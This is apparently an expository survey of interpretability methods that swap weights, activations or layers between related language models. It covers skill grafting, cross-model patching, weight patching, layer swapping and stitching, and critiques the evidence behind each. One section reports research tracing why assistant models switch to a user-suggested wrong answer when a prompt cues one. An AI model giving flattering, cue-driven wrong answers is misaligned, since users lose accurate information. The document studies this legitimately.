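Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how few fine-tuned parameters a base model needs in order to do a task. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the parameters before and after fine-tuning, the grafted model has

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

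The mask $\gamma$ is 1 for each parameter that comes from the fine-tuned model and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The researchers initialized the mask by selecting the parameters that changed most during fine-tuning, then adjusted it by gradient descent to reduce errors on the task.

In RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, grafting at most 0.01% of the parameters (fewer than 8,500) gave an average accuracy of 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and 80.9% on two-sentence tasks when the larger training sets were used. The fully fine-tuned models averaged 92.0% and 84.3%. With these training sets, the grafted models reached at least 95% of the fine-tuned score on every dataset. With much smaller training sets, three of the 13 tasks fell slightly short of 95%. These percentages also include accuracy that guessing alone would achieve. On QNLI, which has two possible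 answers, the grafted model scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%, a recovery of 96%. Recovery falls to 91% if only accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing is counted.

Training chose the mask using correct answers, as it did for SITE, so the mask itself may supply some of the task information. But some evidence suggests the graft inherits the fine-tuned model's behaviour. On two-sentence tasks, the grafted and fine-tuned models gave the same label 89% of the time, whereas models with accuracies of 84% and 81% could agree on as few as 65% of items.

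The grafted parameters do not work on their own, though. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining parameters to zero instead of their pretrained values, the model failed even when it kept 90% of the fine-tuned parameters. The graft works because the pretrained network can already do most of the task. The fine-tuning changes left out of the graft also affected the model, since omitting them reduced the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 13.2 to 3.6 points on two-sentence tasks.

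BitFit, which trains only the bias terms, reached 87.8% on QNLI, almost as high as full fine-tuning. But grafting the biases of a fully fine-tuned model did not recover the skill. Training only the biases can therefore teach a model the skill, but ordinary fine-tuning evidently puts it in other parameters.

Where a skill is stored also depends on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights in training. The small grafts worked for models fine-tuned with plain gradient descent. Models fine-tuned with AdamW, a more common optimiser, performed about as well overall but contained no small graft that worked, unless training also penalised the total movement of the parameters. The skill therefore fits into 8,500 parameters because of how the model was trained, not because the task requires it.

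They also fine-tuned one model on several tasks together and trained a mask for each task. The masks barely overlapped, except for similar tasks, and grafting the regions for some tasks helped mainly with those tasks and related ones. This grafting is the weight version of changing only the sites in A(q, c, s), since all the content comes from the same model. It has the same weakness as SITE's comparison.

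### Two models on the same prompt

Cross-model activation patching falls between swapping activations and swapping weights. It copies activations from one model into another that processes the same prompt, so the donor and recipient prompts can't differ in wording or layout. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to find out why fine-tuning on arithmetic makes a model better at keeping track of objects.

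Their prompts describe seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ask what one of them contains. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, then kept the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | All heads | The base model's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
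| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of heads scored at most 0.01. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism rather than replacing it, because the old circuit retains 88–97% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. But that percentage includes accuracy the base model already had, and the old heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points that arithmetic training added. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models directly for circuits, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original ones. It would therefore be more accurate to say that fine-tuning both strengthened and extended the mechanism.

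In the cross-model swap, replacing the outputs of Llama-7B's circuit heads with those from a fine-tuned model improved Llama-7B's performance on the task. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to clearer information about the position of the right box. Llama-7B could also use the fine-tuned model's activations without conversion, so fine-tuning had left the model's internal representations largely unchanged. But as the relay example shows, the swap cannot identify which weights training improved.

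### Source, routing and execution

*Weight Patching* (2026) tries to locate those weights. It compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, mainly Llama-3.2-3B, on six instructions whose results a program can check, such as writing only in capitals or avoiding commas. These answers run to many tokens, so the score of a single token is a poor measure of success, and the paper instead uses a vector inside the model as the readout.

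1. They run the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction, and average the difference between the residual streams at one position. This gives a vector for each layer.
2. They inject each vector into the base model and keep the layer $a$ where the base model follows the instruction best. In the 3B model this was usually layer 17 of 28. Call the vector from that layer $v$.
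3. They copy the weights of one component $k$ into the base model, run it on a prompt with the instruction, and measure how much closer its state at layer $a$ comes to $v$:

$$E(k) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with } k\text{'s new weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}\right], \qquad F = \text{sim}(\text{state at layer } a,\; v)$$

The components are attention heads and single MLP neurons. For a neuron, the researchers copy all the weights that lead into and out of it. For a head, they copy only the query and output weights, because several heads in the newer Llama models share key and value weights, and copying those would alter every head that shares them. They also swap activations between models, using the same prompt and readout.

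For the capitals instruction, copying weights had the largest effects at neurons in early layers, while swapping activations had the largest effects at attention heads in the middle layers. The paper assigns the components to three roles.

| Role | Components | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Early neurons | Copying their weights into the base model restores much of the behaviour, and ablating them damages it |
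| Routing | Middle heads | Ablating a few of them damages the behaviour, but restoring them alone recovers little |
| Execution | Neurons after the readout layer | Restoring them moves the next-token probabilities towards those of the tuned model |

The middle heads behave like the relay in the invented example. Activation swaps alone would have made them look like the place where training put the ability, and weight swaps help rule that out. These heads also attend much more to the instruction in the tuned model than in the base model, as expected of routing heads.

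However, the readout makes the restored behaviour less surprising than it looks. The researchers chose $v$ because injecting it makes the base model follow the instruction, then chose neurons whose new weights push the state towards $v$. Copying enough of these neurons should therefore have much the same effect as injecting $v$. The ablations are more independent evidence because they test the same neurons in the tuned model.

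As a further check, the researchers took the 20 heads that ranked highest by activation swaps and looked for the neurons that supply them. In Llama-3.2-3B, an average of 35% of the neurons traced from each head had also been found by copying weights. But some overlap would occur anyway, because the tracing score and the quick score that the researchers use to rank neurons both multiply each weight's change by a gradient, so both favour neurons that changed a lot. The overlap for random heads in the same layers would show how much to expect.

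The quick score, a gradient estimate, took under half a minute, while testing every neuron separately took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for a 13B model. The two methods shared 80% of their 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model, so a list of source neurons in a larger model depends heavily on the method used.

### Restoring one task's neurons on six tasks

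The cross-task test copies the weights of the 2,000 highest-ranked early neurons for one instruction from the tuned model into the base model, then measures recovery on all six instructions. These are under 1% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B. Recovery was usually strongest on the instruction used to select the neurons, and this pattern was clearer for neurons found by copying weights than for those traced from activation swaps. The other instructions also recovered to some extent, so the neurons are partly shared across instructions.

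All the content comes from one tuned model, so the test varies only the sites and the evaluation task. No optimiser chose the neurons, so their selection can encode less about the task than SITE's masks can. But each set includes neurons chosen because they push towards its own instruction's vector, which favours the matched case. Injecting each vector and testing it on all six instructions would show how much of the pattern comes from the vectors alone.

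A base model can also recover some instructions more easily than others. Avoiding commas takes only a slight change to the model's usual output, whereas writing everything in capitals affects every word. The fairest comparison is therefore to test different sets of neurons on the same evaluation task and see which set helps most.

The researchers also used their scores to merge models fine-tuned for different purposes. For each component, the merged model takes more from the expert with the higher score there. This gave the best average over six benchmarks in three of four combinations. Most of the advantage came from IFEval, the benchmark that also supplied the six instructions. Without IFEval, another merging method has a higher average in all three. When the code and instruction experts were merged, the IFEval score was 54.0, compared with 35.5 for the instruction expert alone, and even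 plain averaging reached 40.3. Merging evidently does more than preserve the expert's ability, so a merged model's good performance is weak evidence that the scores locate an ability.

### Why shared ancestry matters

Copying neuron 5 from one model into another makes sense only if neuron 5 does a similar job in both. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with their neurons in a different order. Take a network with two neurons that returns its input unchanged:

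$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x$$

The first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. A second network lists the same neurons in reverse order and also returns $x$. If a researcher copies its first neuron into the first position of the original network, the result has two neurons for negative inputs and none for positive ones:

$$f_{\text{swap}}(x) = -2\max(0,-x)$$

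The output for 3 is now 0, and the output for −3 is −6. The transplant fails even though the original networks give the same output for every input, so a failed swap between separately trained models is poor evidence that they work differently.

*Weight Patching* requires two models with the same architecture, one fine-tuned from the other, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to reorder the neurons. The method relies on differences between the two models' weights, so it can't find an ability that the base model already had, however much the tuned model relies on it. The paper adds that what counts as a "source" depends on the size of the parts tested, here heads and neurons, and that the readout was reliable for only six of the IFEval instructions.

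### Attention patterns from successive checkpoints

Successive checkpoints of one training run are even more closely related. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) uses them to study why models switch from correct to incorrect answers when a prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In three assistant models, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs from the prompt without the cue reversed 69–92% of these errors.

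The researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for six such heads into a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model chose the suggested wrong answer on 80% of cued questions before the copy and 81–82% after it. Although the heads' outputs matter a great deal, these weights do not account for the difference between the base model and the assistant.

As a positive control, they copied the assistant's first 12 layers into the base model, and the share rose from 21% to 90%. Copying weights can therefore change this behaviour. But the base model can barely answer questions in chat format, so the same copy also raised its accuracy without a cue from 3% to 72%. Much of the rise in the share may come from the model's new ability to answer.

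The main experiment concerns the last stage of training, when a model that has already learned from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, DPO) learns from rewards (reinforcement learning, RL). It measures how much the cue raises the probability of the suggested wrong answer. This effect grew by about 0.07 between the DPO and RL stages in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

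To find out whether attention explains the growth, Gupta and colleagues swapped only the attention patterns. Both checkpoints process the same prompt, and a head's output at position $i$ becomes

$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i} P^{\text{donor}}_{ij}\, v^{\text{recipient}}_j$$

where $P$ is the pattern and $v_j$ is the value that the head reads at position $j$. The swap changes where the head looks and leaves the recipient's own weights in place. The table gives the share of the difference between checkpoints that each swap moved, on about 55 questions per model. "Readers" are heads that attend mainly to the letter of the suggested answer, and layer 17 of Tulu contains another head important for cue-following.

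| Swapped part | Tulu, into RL | Tulu, into DPO | OLMo, into RL | OLMo, into DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in six middle layers | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Patterns in layer 17 | 0.68 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Patterns in both | 0.88 | 0.89 | – | – |
| Patterns in the three reader layers | −0.29 | −0.27 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Only the queries in the six middle layers | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

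Swapping the middle layers between the checkpoints transfers most of the difference in both directions, and answers to questions without a cue stay correct. For two other kinds of cue, the checkpoints measurably differed in three of four cases, and in those three the same swap transferred 0.48 to 0.78 of the difference.

The researchers had decided beforehand that the middle layers should move more than twice as much as the strongest control set without middle or reader layers. Tulu failed this test because random sets that included layer 17 moved 0.63 to 0.74. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model that also excluded layer 17, and every one moved less than 0.3. This is good evidence that an arbitrary six-layer swap doesn't have this effect. But the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 only after the first controls, and they used the same questions for the second,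 so the narrower claim needs a test on new questions.

The Tulu figures also show that the effect doesn't simply divide between locations. If the middle layers and layer 17 contributed separately, swapping both should move about 1.4 times the difference, but it moves 0.9. The middle layers may work partly by changing what layer 17 attends to, in which case both sites carry the same change at different points along its path. A researcher who tested only one site could mistake it for the only location.

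### Layers from two experts

Bandarkar and colleagues (2024) swapped whole layers to get a model that does mathematics in a target language, because training data for mathematics is scarce in many languages. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on mathematics in English and another on general text in the target language. They then replaced the first and last layers of the mathematics model with those of the language model.

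When a combination like this works, it shows that the parts are compatible. The middle layers can use the states that the new early layers produce, and the new last layers can use the middle layers' output. This alone doesn't show that language lies in the outer layers and mathematics in the middle. Both experts come from the same base model, which already had some ability in mathematics and the language, so a combined model may do well even if neither ability is located in particular layers.

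Three further tests would give evidence about location. The first is to reverse the combination, taking the outer layers from the mathematics expert and the middle layers from the language expert. If this model performs equally well, it doesn't matter which expert supplies which layers. The second is to put the *base* model's outer layers into the mathematics expert. If they help as much as the language expert's, the gain came from undoing harm that mathematics training did to the outer layers, not from new knowledge of the language. The third is to replace the language expert's outer layers, where the language knowledge supposedly lies, with the base model's, and measure how much of its ability in the target language it loses.

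### Model stitching and trained connectors

Models without a common ancestor generally need a translator. In model stitching, a researcher joins the first $k$ layers of model A to the later layers of model B through a connector $T$, often a single linear layer, and trains only the connector:

$$\text{output} = B_{>k}\big(T(A_{\le k}(x))\big)$$

If the stitched model performs well, $T$ can turn A's state at layer $k$ into one that B can use. Researchers have often taken this as a sign that the two models represent the same information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) warn that a trained connector can hide differences in what the models use.

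Suppose model A sorts pictures by colour and model B sorts them by shape, and that every red object in the training pictures is round and every blue one is square. The connector can learn to turn A's state for "red" into B's state for "round". The stitched model then labels the shape correctly in all of these pictures, even though A's layers may contain no information about shape. It would fail on a picture of a red square, which it would label round.

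The connector plays the same role here as an unrestricted alignment map within one model, so the same check applies. If a connector trained on a version of A with random weights works nearly as well as one trained on A itself, the success is due mostly to the connector and B.
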